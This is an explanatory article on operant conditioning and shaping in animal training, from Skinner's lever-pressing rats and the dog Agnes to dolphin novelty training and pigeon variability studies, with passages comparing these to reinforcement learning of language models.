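# Shaping, emitted behavior and instinctive drift in animal learning, and their counterparts in training language models

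## Reinforcement and emitted behavior: the basic ideas

Operant conditioning is a form of learning in which the consequences of an animal's behavior change how often the animal repeats it. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner developed much of its vocabulary in the 1930s while studying laboratory rats. Animal trainers use it to build new behavior in small steps, a method called shaping. Some trained animals later return to innate habits even when they lose food by doing so, which psychologists call instinctive drift. Computer scientists now train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a procedure that looks similar, though how much the two share depends on their details. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and the score changes how likely the model is to produce similar answers.

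### A rat and a lever

In *The Behavior of Organisms*, Skinner (1938) described a small, dark, soundproof box. A thin brass lever ran along one wall, eight to ten centimeters above the floor, and a press of about ten grams moved it down a centimeter and a half. Below the lever was a tray, and a magazine behind the wall could drop food pellets one at a time. Skinner first had the magazine drop 50 to 200 pellets, until each hungry rat went to the tray whenever it heard the magazine. Then he connected the lever to the magazine, so that a press produced a pellet, and left the rat alone.

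One of Skinner's rats first pressed the lever five minutes after its release. A pellet dropped, and the rat's behavior did not visibly change. The second press came 51½ minutes later, the third 47½ minutes after that, and the fourth after another 25 minutes. The next gaps were only 43, 21, 28, 10, 10 and 15 seconds, and from there the rat pressed at a steady rate until it began to get full. It was the slowest learner of the 75 rats that learned. Twenty of them reached roughly full speed after a single pellet. Three other rats, which pressed only about once an hour, had not learned after three hours, and Skinner did not continue with them.

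Psychologists call the collapse of those gaps reinforcement, meaning an increase in the frequency of a response because of the consequence that follows it. Food therefore counts as reinforcement only if it has this effect. The definition can sound circular, since pressing increases because the pellet reinforces it, and the pellet reinforces pressing because pressing increases. Skinner argued that it was not, because some stimuli produce the increase and others do not, and an experimenter has to find out which. That answer is most useful if the finding carries over, so that food that strengthens a hungry rat's lever pressing also strengthens its other responses. It often does, but some responses are hard to strengthen this way.

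A pellet reinforces pressing only if it depends on the press, and the rule that makes an outcome depend on a response is called a contingency. Skinner tested the need for a contingency with a rat whose pressing had fallen to two presses in 25 minutes. He gave it three free pellets, and it pressed five times in the next 18 minutes. He then reconnected the lever, let the rat earn three pellets with three presses, and disconnected the lever again. A sizeable run of unrewarded presses followed. The amount of food was the same both times, but only the earned pellets brought the pressing back. The evidence is weak because Skinner tested one rat and gave the free pellets first, but the test does separate the effect of food itself from the effect of earning it.

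Skinner came across the opposite process by accident. This process, extinction, is the decline of a response that no longer brings its reinforcer. In *A Case History in Scientific Method*, a 1955 talk, he recalled that a food magazine jammed and the rat's unrewarded pressing declined in an orderly way. He first treated the jam as a defect and fixed it, but later began disconnecting the magazine on purpose. The decline is not smooth. Four rats that had each earned about a hundred pellets began the next day with a fast burst of presses when the lever stopped delivering food, then alternated between pauses and new bursts, and within an hour had slowed to roughly their untrained rate. One of them, put back in the box two days later with no further training, started pressing at many times the rate at which it had stopped.

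A rat can press a lever with either paw, or both. Skinner counted any movement that drove the lever down as a press, including the rare case of a rat that stood on its hind legs, lost its balance and fell on it. An operant is a class of responses like this, which an observer identifies by their common effect and not by the muscles involved. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, complained that learning theorists and ethologists (biologists who study the natural behavior of animals) both tended to gloss over the difference between these two ways of defining a response. The difference matters because the magazine delivers a pellet whenever the lever goes down, whether or not the rat made the movement the experimenter had in mind.

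### Elicited and emitted behavior

Some responses are elicited, meaning that a stimulus triggers them. A cinder in the eye makes the eyelid close, so an experimenter can produce a blink on demand. Ivan Pavlov's experiments with dogs relied on responses of this kind. Food in the mouth elicits saliva, and if a tone regularly sounds just before the food, the tone comes to elicit saliva too. In Pavlovian conditioning, as this is now called, the animal learns that one event predicts another, and the second event follows the first whatever the animal does.

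Skinner (1935) argued that there were at least two major types of conditioned reflex. Skinner (1937) gave the distinction its lasting terms in a reply to two critics, Konorski and Miller. In one type the reinforcer is contingent on a stimulus, such as Pavlov's tone, and in the other it is contingent on a response. He called behavior that a specific stimulus elicits "respondent", and behavior that occurs without such a stimulus "operant". A year later he described operant behavior as behavior that the organism emits. He knew of no stimulus that would make an untrained rat press a lever the way a shock makes a dog flex its leg, so the experimenter "must wait for it to come out."

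Skinner accepted that something sets off emitted behavior, but said that it does not lie in the environment, where an experimenter could get at it. The same movement can be emitted on one occasion and triggered by a stimulus on another. For example, a dog can flex its leg because of a shock, or when nobody has done anything to it. One objection is that there may always be a trigger which nobody has noticed. Skinner replied that insisting on an unseen stimulus is itself an appeal to ignorance, and that an observer can measure how often a response occurs without settling the matter. In practice, a trainer can treat lever pressing as emitted because, even if it has a hidden trigger, the trainer does not have access to it.

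Stimuli still affect emitted behavior. Suppose a press produces food only while a light is on. After some training, the rat presses mostly when it sees the light. The light makes a press more likely but doesn't force one, and psychologists call it a discriminative stimulus. Skinner said that such a stimulus sets the occasion for a response.

The two kinds of conditioning differ most sharply in how they start. The link between tone and saliva may begin with no strength, because the experimenter can produce saliva with food and pair the tone with it. An operant's strength, Skinner wrote, "cannot begin at zero", because at least one response must occur before it can be reinforced. His lever suited him partly because rats pressed it without training, between one and ten or more times an hour (their operant level). Fewer than one rat in a hundred never pressed it.

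Reinforcing a response also strengthens others that resemble it, an effect Skinner called induction. A rat that has earned pellets for ordinary lever presses will therefore produce some that are a little harder or longer than usual, and shaping builds on these variations. But induction extends only to behavior close to what the animal already does, which differs by species. Verplanck argued that an animal's genetic characteristics set its repertoire, the behaviors it will produce with any appreciable probability, and that learning operates within those limits. When he tried to apply what he knew about hungry rats to guinea pigs, he found it almost impossible to reproduce the familiar relation between food deprivation and lever pressing.

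Skinner later compared this kind of learning to natural selection, and "selection by consequences" became a common name for the idea. The animals of a species vary, and the environment lets some variants leave more offspring than others. Similarly, a rat's behavior varies from minute to minute, and food makes some of it more frequent. In both cases the variant has to appear before the environment can favor it, and nothing needs to foresee the result. The comparison is looser on inheritance, because organisms pass on copies of their genes, whereas a reinforced lever press changes the rat without passing on any copies.

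### Rewarding some responses and not others

Skinner made the pellets for his early experiments by hand. In his 1955 talk, he recalled working out one Saturday afternoon that he would run out by half past ten on Monday morning unless he spent the rest of the day at the pill machine. He asked himself why every press had to be rewarded, and began to reward only one press a minute. The pellets lasted, and the rats settled at a steady rate of pressing.

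Such a rule, which fixes which responses get the reinforcer, is called a schedule. That one was based on time. Skinner soon tried counting responses instead, hoping to keep a rat's hunger constant (a hungrier rat would work faster, eat sooner and slow down again). This failed, but it led him to the ratio schedule, in which food comes after a certain number of responses. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, his 1957 article in American Scientist, describes pigeons that pecked a plastic disk at a high overall rate for one helping of grain every 210 pecks, and in some experiments every 900, usually with a short pause after eating. Factory piecework pays on the same principle. If the required number varies unpredictably around an average, the schedule is a variable ratio. Gambling machines pay this way, and animals on such a schedule will keep working at a net loss.

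Behavior built this way is hard to extinguish. After long exposure to the 900-peck schedule, one pigeon went into the box with the food disconnected and pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours, or about four and a half pecks a second.

Such infrequent reward can keep a response going, but it is a poor way to start one. An untrained rat that pressed ten times an hour would take 90 hours to reach its 900th press and earn its first pellet, and nothing would strengthen its pressing before then.

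### How a language model learns from reward

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. In pretraining, engineers run enormous quantities of text through it, such as books, web pages and computer code. At each point, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody grades answers at this stage. The pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, and plausible text includes wrong sums and bad advice as well as working programs, because people have written plenty of all three.

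To sample an answer from the model, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the model again to get the next set of probabilities, and repeats until the answer is complete. A token with a probability of one in ten comes up about one time in ten, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Researchers call each complete output a rollout and the probabilities that govern the model's choices its policy.

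Reinforcement learning starts from there. Suppose engineers give the model an arithmetic problem and sample a hundred rollouts, eight of which end in the right answer. A checking program gives those eight a score of one and the others zero. (Where no program can check the answer, a second model trained on people's judgments often supplies the score.) An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the high-scoring rollouts more probable and those in the other rollouts less probable. On the next round, perhaps eleven are right. The engineers repeat the process over many rounds and many problems.

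Training a model this way resembles the lever box in the order of events. The rat or the model produces something, an outcome follows that depends on what it produced, and the chance of producing it again goes up or down. The checker, like the magazine, typically registers only an effect. A rollout that reaches the right number by muddled reasoning scores as well as one that reasons correctly, just as the rat that fell on the lever got its pellet. A prompt normally shifts the probabilities of many possible answers rather than fixing one. So although a model answers only when prompted, the prompt is closer to the light that signals when pressing will produce food than to a stimulus that elicits a blink.

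Other parts of the comparison are weaker. A model has no hunger for a score to satisfy; instead, an algorithm outside the model uses the score to change its parameters. The sources of the two repertoires also differ. A rat's behavior in a new box depends on its species and its own short life, while a pretrained model's output depends on a vast body of text written by people, most of it unrelated to the task that engineers now want to reward.

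## Where the first response comes from

Training has to start from what the animal already does. To measure how often a rat presses a lever before training, called the operant level, an experimenter disconnects the lever from the food magazine and counts the presses over an hour or more. The count depends on the rat and the box. For example, a lever that moves at ten grams records nudges that a stiffer one would miss. If the count is zero, the rat may still press occasionally, but too rarely to be seen in that time.

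### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a response has probability p of occurring on any one occasion, such as a ten-second stretch of time. The chance that it fails to occur N times in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. That chance reaches one half when N is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 0.69/p when p is small, and 95% when N is about 3/p. The same formula gives the number of rollouts a language model needs for a given chance of at least one success.

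| Probability on each occasion | Occasions for an even chance | Occasions for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If an occasion comes every ten seconds, a trainer waiting for a one-in-a-thousand response has an even chance of seeing it within just under two hours, but needs more than eight hours for a 95% chance. The last column also shows how little a trainer can conclude from not seeing the response. After 299 occasions without it, the trainer can be fairly confident only that its probability is below about one in a hundred.

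Complicated behavior is rare because the probabilities of its parts multiply. If a trick has three unrelated parts and each happens one time in ten, the whole trick happens one time in a thousand. Trainers therefore usually reward the parts first and raise the criterion step by step.

The formula assumes that p stays the same and that each occasion is independent of the last, but neither is quite true of animals. An unrewarded animal often repeats the same behavior, so a second hour of watching may add little to the first. Animals also differ in p. If half the rats in a group press on one occasion in 500 and the other half never press, the average is one in a thousand, but no amount of waiting will get more than half of them to press. A single response may also not be enough for an animal to learn, since Skinner's slowest learner needed four.

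### Ways to get a first response

The easiest responses to train are those that the species already produces often. In 1952 the American magazine LOOK brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to make her run up a wall. He did it in 20 minutes, using cubes of beef as the reward. Peterson (2001), in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, called the choice of dog lucky, because Dalmatians are notorious for jumping up, and doubted that every breed could have got as high in the time. Agnes already jumped, so Skinner only had to get her to jump higher and in the right place.

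Hunger and the approach of food also produce behavior. Psychologists call this induction, as in Segal's 1972 chapter *Induction and the Provenance of Operants*, though Skinner used the word to mean that reinforcing one response strengthens others like it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated and extended an experiment of Skinner's in which a hungry pigeon receives food from time to time whatever it does. The birds settled into a pattern of "interim activities" just after food, then a "terminal response" that began toward the end of the interval and continued until the next delivery. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that a theory of conditioning needs separate principles to explain where behavior originates and what reward then does to it.

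Verplanck described an unplanned case. The experimenter, O. R. Lindsley, gave 20 rats food pellets for one hour a day and then removed the leftovers by hand. On the second day one rat seized a pellet, retreated to the back of the cage and held on to it. By the end of the week all 20 were doing this, and many started as soon as he unlatched the door. Keeping the pellet may have reinforced the later seizures, but it cannot explain the first one. In *Rethinking Reinforcement*, Baum (2012) went much further. He argued that the concept of reinforcement is incomplete and almost certainly incorrect, and he gave induction a central place in his alternative account. Even on the ordinary view, food here both brings out some behavior and strengthens whatever behavior it follows.

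A trainer can also produce the movement directly, for instance by lifting a dog's paw and then feeding the dog. The trainer doesn't have to wait for the dog to lift its paw unprompted, but the food follows whatever the dog is doing at the time, which may just be letting its leg go limp. The trainer therefore has to give less and less help until the dog lifts the paw itself.

Skinner's 1937 exchange with Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller dealt partly with whether a trainer needs to force the first response. Skinner's reply gave the impression that he had trained rats to press a lever by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a press, which would have meant that a trainer could get the response without forcing it. According to Peterson, he had not done this. Skinner admitted this some 40 years later, adding, "I was sure it could be done."

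Prompts are less intrusive than guidance. Skinner had put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge how high Agnes lifted her head, but the photographs suggested to Peterson that she was jumping at the stripes. Trainers now use targets on purpose, teaching a dog to touch one and then moving it up the wall. Peterson guessed that this method would have cut the 20 minutes to five or ten. The trainer has to teach touching by reinforcement only once, and can then use the target to draw out movements the dog would seldom make on its own. A new object can work in a similar way. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, recommended putting one in front of an animal and rewarding any response to it, such as sniffing it or climbing into it.

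Some animals can copy others. In *Imitation of Novel Intransitive Body Actions in a Beluga Whale (Delphinapterus leucas)*, a trainer taught a beluga that a hand gesture meant "do what the other whale just did". The trainers tested the command with actions the beluga already knew and then with new ones, over 48 sessions across 474 days. They rewarded correct copies and repeated failed trials, up to four in a row. The rewards could teach the whale to copy, but the form of each action came from the other whale's demonstration.

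### What happens when the food stops

A trainer can also raise the odds of a first response by making behavior more varied. Behavior always varies somewhat, and Epstein (1991) pointed out that even a rat's lever press differs slightly each time. Steady reward tends to reduce this variation, and withholding reward brings some of it back. Antonitis (1951) fed rats for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 centimeters long, yet the rats came to poke at one place or a few. When he stopped the food, their pokes spread out again. When Verplanck's rats first met a period without food, they bit and shook the lever and attacked a cardboard triangle that marked the unrewarded periods. Most of them later learned to remove the triangle neatly and go back to pressing.

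Stopping the food increases variation only to a limited extent. Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) gave rats two levers and a key, and fed some of them only for pressing the left lever, the key and the right lever, in that order. Others got food for varying the order. When the food stopped, both groups responded less and less. The most common sequences stayed the most common, although the rarest became slightly more frequent. Stopping the food therefore helps a trainer mainly when the animal already does something close to the wanted response. If the animal goes unfed for too long, it may stop responding, which ends the session.

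Less frequent reward may have a milder effect of the same kind. Stahlman, Roberts and Blaisdell (2010) discussed a proposal by Gharib and colleagues that animals vary the form of their responses more when they expect less reward. But Grunow and Neuringer (2002) found that variability in four groups of rats depended more on how much variation the schedule required than on how often the rats received food. When food became scarcer, rats that could earn it with repetitive sequences became slightly more variable, and rats that had to vary a great deal became slightly less so.

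### Rewarding what is new

In the early 1960s, trainers at Sea Life Park, an oceanarium in Hawaii, showed audiences how to start a new behavior. In each show they picked a behavior that had not yet earned Malia, a rough-toothed dolphin, any fish, and rewarded it. One day Malia swam fast, rolled onto her back, raised her tail into the air and coasted across the tank, a behavior nobody had picked. Over the next few weeks she swam in corkscrews and, upside down, drew lines in the silt with her fin.

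Pryor, Haag and O'Reilly (1969) tried to repeat this with Hou, a young and less experienced dolphin of the same species. In each session they aimed to reward a type of movement they had not rewarded in earlier sessions. Any movement outside normal swimming could count. They blew a whistle as the movement happened, then gave Hou a small fish. Three observers, one at an underwater window, recorded what Hou did.

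Progress was slow at first. After leaping out of the water stopped earning her fish, Hou kept leaping in front of the trainer, turning over and circling back, 25 times in 12½ minutes. Then she laid her head on the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet, and the trainer rewarded that. On the 16th day, Hou became extremely active as soon as the trainer appeared. She performed a new mid-air flip 44 times, along with three other movements the observers had not seen her do before. Training ended after 32 or 33 sessions (Pryor and Chase give both figures) because the movements had become too complex for the trainers to tell apart.

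The 1969 report described both dolphins' responses as previously unknown in the species. Pryor and Chase limited this claim to Malia and said that Hou's responses were within the normal range. They acknowledged that the trainers could not keep to the plan and sometimes rewarded old behavior to keep Hou working. Holth (2012), in *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, used the original report to question whether the trainers had reinforced novelty itself. Hou's first new behavior came when the trainers stopped rewarding an old one, which is what extinction alone would produce. The burst on the 16th day is harder to explain that way, but the study had no comparison dolphin that received the same fish without having to do anything new.

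The method seems to work with other dolphins. In *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, Yeater et al. (2024) reported on 12 bottlenose dolphins whose trainers gave more fish for a behavior very different from the last one, and as little as one fish for a similar one. Several dolphins invented behaviors, although some produced far more variety than others.

### Pigeons on two keys

Variety is easier to measure in pigeons pecking two keys than in dolphins. Eight pecks on a left and a right key can make 2⁸ = 256 different sequences, and a computer can record every one. Barry Schwartz used this arrangement in 1982 and concluded that reinforcement could not produce variety. His pigeons earned food only if a sequence differed from their previous one and contained exactly four pecks on each key. A fifth peck on either key ended the trial with a timeout, a short period when they could not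 earn food. The birds earned food on only 36% of trials and kept repeating a favorite sequence.

Page and Neuringer (1985) suspected the four-peck rule. Only 70 of the 256 sequences satisfy it, and a simulated bird that pecked at random earned food on 29% of trials. When they dropped the rule and required only that the sequence be different, real pigeons earned food on more than 90% of trials. But the birds' behavior changed less than that figure suggests. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) points out that in the first experiment the birds produced almost the same percentage of different sequences with and without the rule, so dropping it made varied pecking earn food more often without making the birds vary more.

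In another experiment Page and Neuringer made the requirement stricter, so that a sequence had to differ from the last 5, and eventually from the last 50. The percentage of different sequences rose until the requirement reached 25 and then fell slightly. A pigeon is unlikely to remember 50 sequences of eight pecks, but a bird that pecked at random would differ from all of the previous 50 with probability (255/256)⁵⁰, or about 82%.

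The yoked control was the most important test. Timeouts are short spells without food, and going without food makes animals more variable, so the requirement to vary might not have caused the variety. Page and Neuringer recorded which of each bird's trials had ended in food and which in a timeout, then gave the same bird food and timeouts in the same order regardless of what it pecked. They compared the two conditions using the U value, U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n, where n is the number of possible sequences and pᵢ is the share of trials on which the bird produced sequence i. A bird that always repeats one sequence scores 0, a bird that uses all 256 equally often scores 1, and one that divides its trials equally among four scores 2/8, or 0.25. The pigeons varied significantly more when food depended on varying, and many later experiments have confirmed this.

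### Variety as a by-product

Nergaard and Holth accept that result but dispute what it means. They compare it with rewarding an animal for a faster heartbeat. The heart may speed up, but only because the animal has learned to move more. Similarly, suppose a pigeon earns food for one sequence, and the next few sequences must differ from it to earn food. Repeating the first sequence earns nothing, so it weakens. Another sequence then earns food, strengthens, and weakens in turn. No sequence stays strong for long, so the record looks random even though food has strengthened only particular sequences. Armando Machado and Lourenço Barba had earlier proposed similar accounts.

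On this account, the yoked control leaves out the crucial factor because it matches the total amount of food withheld but not which sequences go unrewarded. A yoked bird can peck the same sequence all day and still get food on some trials, so no particular sequence has to go unrewarded for long.

Nergaard and Holth also list ways that reinforced variability differs from other reinforced behavior. Responses usually match the requirement more closely as food gets nearer, but variability declines. Delays between responses usually weaken learning, but Morris's pigeons did better with them. Each four-peck sequence had to differ from the previous two. The pigeons succeeded on fewer than 32% of sequences when they could peck freely and on about 75% when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck.

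Neuringer proposes that variable behavior comes from something like an internal random generator, and that remembering earlier pecks interferes with it. This fits the effect of pauses and the finding that alcohol disrupts rats that have to repeat a sequence but hardly affects rats that have to vary. Chance is enough to explain one of the supposed anomalies, that birds earn food more often when the sequences are longer. A bird that pecked at random would differ from its last five sequences with probability (15/16)⁵, or about 72%, with four pecks, and about 98% with eight.

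Other experiments count against the simplest version of the by-product account, in which missing food just makes animals more erratic. Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) switched rats, without any signal, between periods that rewarded varying and periods that rewarded only four left presses. Each switch interrupted the food, but variability rose only after switches to the varying periods and fell after switches to the others. This does not rule out Nergaard and Holth's version, in which food strengthens four left presses in one period and many sequences in the other. A result from Denney and Neuringer (1998) is harder for that version to explain. One light signaled that only varied sequences would earn food, and another signaled that rats would get food just as often whether they varied or not. The difference in variability was greatest immediately after the light changed, before food or its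 absence in the new period could have much effect on individual sequences. A defender could reply that each light had come to control its own spread of sequence strengths, and these experiments do not settle that.

Trainers can use the effect whichever explanation is right. Neuringer, Deiss and Olson (2000) tried to teach rats a very hard sequence of presses (left, left, right, left, right) and fed them whenever they produced it. One group got no other food, and its pressing died out. A second group also received food about once a minute for any sequence at all. These rats pressed at a high rate throughout the experiment but varied their sequences too little to produce the target often enough to learn it. A third group had to vary its sequences to get the same extra food, and it was the only one that learned the target.

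## How shaping builds a new response

Shaping lets a trainer begin long before the target response appears. The trainer reinforces responses that come a little closer to the target than usual, waits until those are common, and then reinforces only the ones that come closer still. Each stage is a successive approximation to the target. (In machine learning, "reward shaping" means adding terms to a reward function, which is a different procedure.)

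### From the lever to the bowling pigeon

Skinner described the idea behind shaping in Chapter 8 of his 1938 book, which covers his studies of response differentiation. In response differentiation, the experimenter reinforces some variants of a response and not others until the reinforced variants predominate. Peterson (2004), in *A day of great illumination*, called those studies seminal but found that Skinner first shaped a response by hand in 1943. Before then, his equipment delivered the food, even for Pliny, a rat that appeared in *Life* magazine in 1937 working a slot machine.

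A lever registers only presses, but a person watching the rat can also reward it for turning toward the lever or lifting a paw near it.

In 1943 Skinner, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman were working on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. The food company General Mills was sponsoring them to develop a missile guidance system. As Skinner explained in *Pigeons in a Pelican*, a lens projected an image of the target onto a screen, a pigeon pecked at the image, and the position of the pecks steered the missile. The team had already used differential reinforcement, feeding birds for harder pecks until some pecked so hard that the base of the beak became inflamed.

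While Skinner and his colleagues waited for the government to approve their next steps, they tried to teach a pigeon to bowl. Pryor's *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping* describes how Skinner detached the switch from the automatic feeder and worked it himself. He fed the pigeon first when it looked at the ball, then when it touched the ball, and then when it pecked the ball harder. Very soon the bird was knocking the ball all over the compartment. Skinner wrote that the result "amazed us" (*Cumulative Record. Chapter 11*, posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022). His colleague Breland was so impressed that he gave up his career in psychology to train animals commercially.

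Skinner's amazement is a little odd, since he had been sure in 1937 that the method would work on rats. He seems to have been surprised by how fast it worked. Peterson thought the day mattered to Skinner mainly because of what it suggested about human social behavior, especially speech, where people react to each other from moment to moment much as Skinner reacted to the pigeon.

### Agnes and the camera flash

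Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals* was the first to use the word "shaping" in print and the first to describe the clicker, a small noisemaker that he called a "cricket". Skinner explained how to teach a dog a kind of dance step, in which it lifts its head and turns to the right, and said that a single session should be enough. Peterson suspected that Skinner had never tried this. Skinner may have seen or heard about it from Breland and his wife Marian, who were training dogs by then, but he doesn't mention it in his autobiographies. If Peterson is right, Skinner was again more confident about shaping than his own experience justified.

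Joseph Roddy, a writer for LOOK, read the article and asked for pictures, so Skinner trained a Dalmatian named Agnes to run up a wall. He used the photographer's flash as his clicker. Before the session, he had the flash go off and immediately gave Agnes a cube of beef, until the flash itself worked as a reward. This also kept her from being frightened of it. During training, the flash went off whenever she met the current criterion, so each success was photographed. Peterson wondered whether Skinner took the idea from Guthrie and Horton, who published a study in 1946 in which a cat set off a camera by pushing a pole.

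Charles Ferster, a graduate student of Skinner's, then taught Agnes to step on the pedal of a kitchen wastebasket and pop the lid open, again with the flash as the signal. The pictures record the steps well, but they show little about how often Agnes failed between successes, because the flash marked only the successes.

The demonstration was persuasive because Roddy, who doubted the method, chose the trick. It is weaker evidence that the method works equally well on any dog, because running up a wall isn't easy for every breed and Agnes came from one that jumps readily. Skinner had claimed in his article that all normal dogs learn about equally easily, but he had in mind the trick of touching a cupboard handle with the nose, which is easy for any breed.

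### The procedure, step by step

The trainer first needs a signal that can follow a response at once. Skinner warned that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect of a reward, and a trainer can't get food to a dog that fast. By the time the food arrives, the dog may have lowered its head or turned away, and the food strengthens that movement instead. A click solves this if the dog has learned that food follows it. Psychologists call such a signal a conditioned reinforcer. Skinner advised against whistles because the trainer has to draw a breath first.

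To set up the signal, the trainer tosses the hungry dog pieces of food, no more than once or twice a minute, until it eats them without delay. The pieces should be so small that 30 or 40 of them barely reduce its hunger. Next the trainer sounds the clicker just before tossing each piece. The dog will probably start begging at this stage, so the trainer clicks only when it has turned away. The signal is ready when the dog, whatever its position, turns at once on hearing the click and goes to where the food lands.

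The trainer then sets the first criterion, which must be something the dog already does. To teach a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard, Skinner began by rewarding any turn toward the cupboard. If the dog sat still, he rewarded any movement, however slight. He told trainers not to touch the dog, talk to it or coax it. Rewarding only responses that meet a criterion is called differential reinforcement. Within a few rewards, the dog faces the cupboard most of the time.

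The trainer then raises the criterion. Facing the cupboard no longer earns a click, but moving nearer to it does. Later the dog must bring its nose close to the handle to earn a click, and finally it must touch the handle. According to Skinner, a beginner can usually do all this in five minutes. Before teaching another trick, the trainer should stop rewarding the touch until the dog gives it up, so that the old response doesn't get in the way.

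Some tricks consist of several actions in order, such as rolling over, fetching a ball and sitting down. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* describes how a trainer can teach such a sequence. The trainer rewards the dog for rolling over until it does so consistently, and then rewards it only if it also fetches the ball after rolling. If the dog does each action one time in ten, it does the whole trick one time in a thousand. Teaching one action at a time then takes about ten opportunities for the first roll, ten more for a fetch after a roll, and another ten for a sit after both, plus the practice that makes each action reliable. The paper argues that waiting for the whole trick would be slow whatever learning rule the animal used, so a cleverer animal would still benefit from shaping.

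Zoos now use shaping for medical care and handling. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* lists chimpanzees and grizzly bears that let staff take blood samples, and antelopes that reliably walk into crates.

People also shape each other by accident. Skinner's example is a busy mother who answers her child only when it raises its voice. The child's calls get louder on average. She gets used to the new level and again answers only the loudest calls, which makes the child louder still. A whining tone can develop in the same way, since it is more likely to get her attention. She is raising the criterion just as Skinner did with the dog's head. Skinner's remedy was to answer most calls of acceptable loudness and never the annoying ones.

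### Why raising the criterion works so fast

A made-up example shows how much difference a few steps of shaping can make. Suppose a dog lifts its head to a different height every five seconds, and the heights follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. About two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the mean. The trainer wants a lift four standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in 32,000 responses. Without intermediate steps, the trainer would have to watch about 22,000 responses, or 30 hours of head lifts, for an even chance of seeing one that high.

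Instead, the trainer rewards any response more than one standard deviation above the mean. About one response in six qualifies, and the average height of these responses is about 1.5 standard deviations above the old mean. If the dog's responses come to center on that average, with the same spread as before, the target is then only 2.5 standard deviations away, and about one response in 160 reaches it. The table continues the process, with all heights in standard deviations above the starting mean.

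| Steps completed | Mean height | Next criterion | Responses that reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 (the target) | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | none | about 7 in 10 |

The dog earns food for one response in six throughout. If each step takes 30 rewards, the trainer can begin rewarding the target response after about 380 responses, or just over half an hour.

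The gain is so large because a normal curve falls steeply at its edges. Its height is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Moving the mean 1.5 standard deviations closer to a target four standard deviations away makes the target about 200 times more common, while the same shift toward a target one standard deviation away makes it only about four times more common. Shaping therefore saves the most time on responses that are initially very rare.

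The example makes some generous assumptions. A dog's mean response may not move all the way to the average of the rewarded responses, and then the trainer needs more steps. A normal curve has no upper limit, but a dog can't lift its head higher than its body allows, so the real chance of reaching a target may be zero at the start and stay zero. The most important assumption is that the spread stays the same, because reward can change it.

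### Steps that are too large or too small

If the trainer in the example began by rewarding only responses three standard deviations above the mean, those responses would average about 3.3, roughly twice the shift that the easier criterion produces. But only about one response in 740 would qualify, so the dog would take an hour on average to earn its first piece of food, and it would probably stop responding long before then. A trainer can make a smaller version of this mistake at any stage. Skinner warned that a trainer who withholds the reward too long while the dog is learning to approach the cupboard may lose the facing response and have to reinforce it again.

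Every step involves some of this risk, because responses that used to earn food stop earning it. But the extra variation that follows can also help, since some of the new responses may meet the higher criterion. Stahlman and colleagues cautioned that this variation is hard to interpret, because the animal's rate of responding and its expectation of food change at the same time. Researchers have also usually measured variation in the feature that the reward had been selecting, so a wider spread may only mean that the earlier training is wearing off. A trainer benefits either way, as long as some of the new responses go in the right direction.

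An animal can get stuck at an intermediate form of the response if the steps are too small or last too long. In *Variability of response location for pigeons responding under continuous reinforcement*, Eckerman and Lanson (1969) found much the same pattern in pigeons that Antonitis had found in rats. The birds' pecks on a ten-inch-wide key clustered in a narrow area when every peck earned food, and spread out again when only some pecks, or none, did.

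In the numerical example, suppose the dog's mean again rises by 1.5 after the first step, but practice at that level halves its spread. The target is still 2.5 of the original units away, which is now five standard deviations. Only about one response in 3.5 million would reach it, making the target over a hundred times rarer than before training, even though the dog's average has improved. If the spread shrinks to less than about five eighths of its original size, completing the step makes the target less likely, and the trainer depends even more on the next criterion being close to what the dog now does.

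Pigeons don't always narrow their pecking like this. In one experiment, researchers could shape birds to peck at any of 12 positions, but the birds spread their pecks across the whole range even when every peck earned food. The risk of narrowing therefore varies with the conditions. Trainers can reduce it by moving on promptly, or by rewarding only some of the responses at an intermediate stage.

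Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, tested how the size and pace of steps affect shaping. Their pigeons pecked within a ten-inch-wide area, and only pecks at certain positions earned grain. The experimenters gradually moved those positions back and forth across the area, and the birds' pecks followed. They tried steps from half an inch to three inches and gave the birds between 25 and 400 rewards at each step. Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the pecks further. Moving to the next step after 25 rewards was about as effective as waiting for 400. The experimenters concluded that shaping is most efficient with rapid and relatively large steps.

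Moving a pigeon's pecks nine inches in half-inch steps, with 400 rewards a step, would take 7,200 rewards. With three-inch steps and 25 rewards each, it would take 75. The result suggests that a trainer who waits for each stage to become perfect is wasting time.

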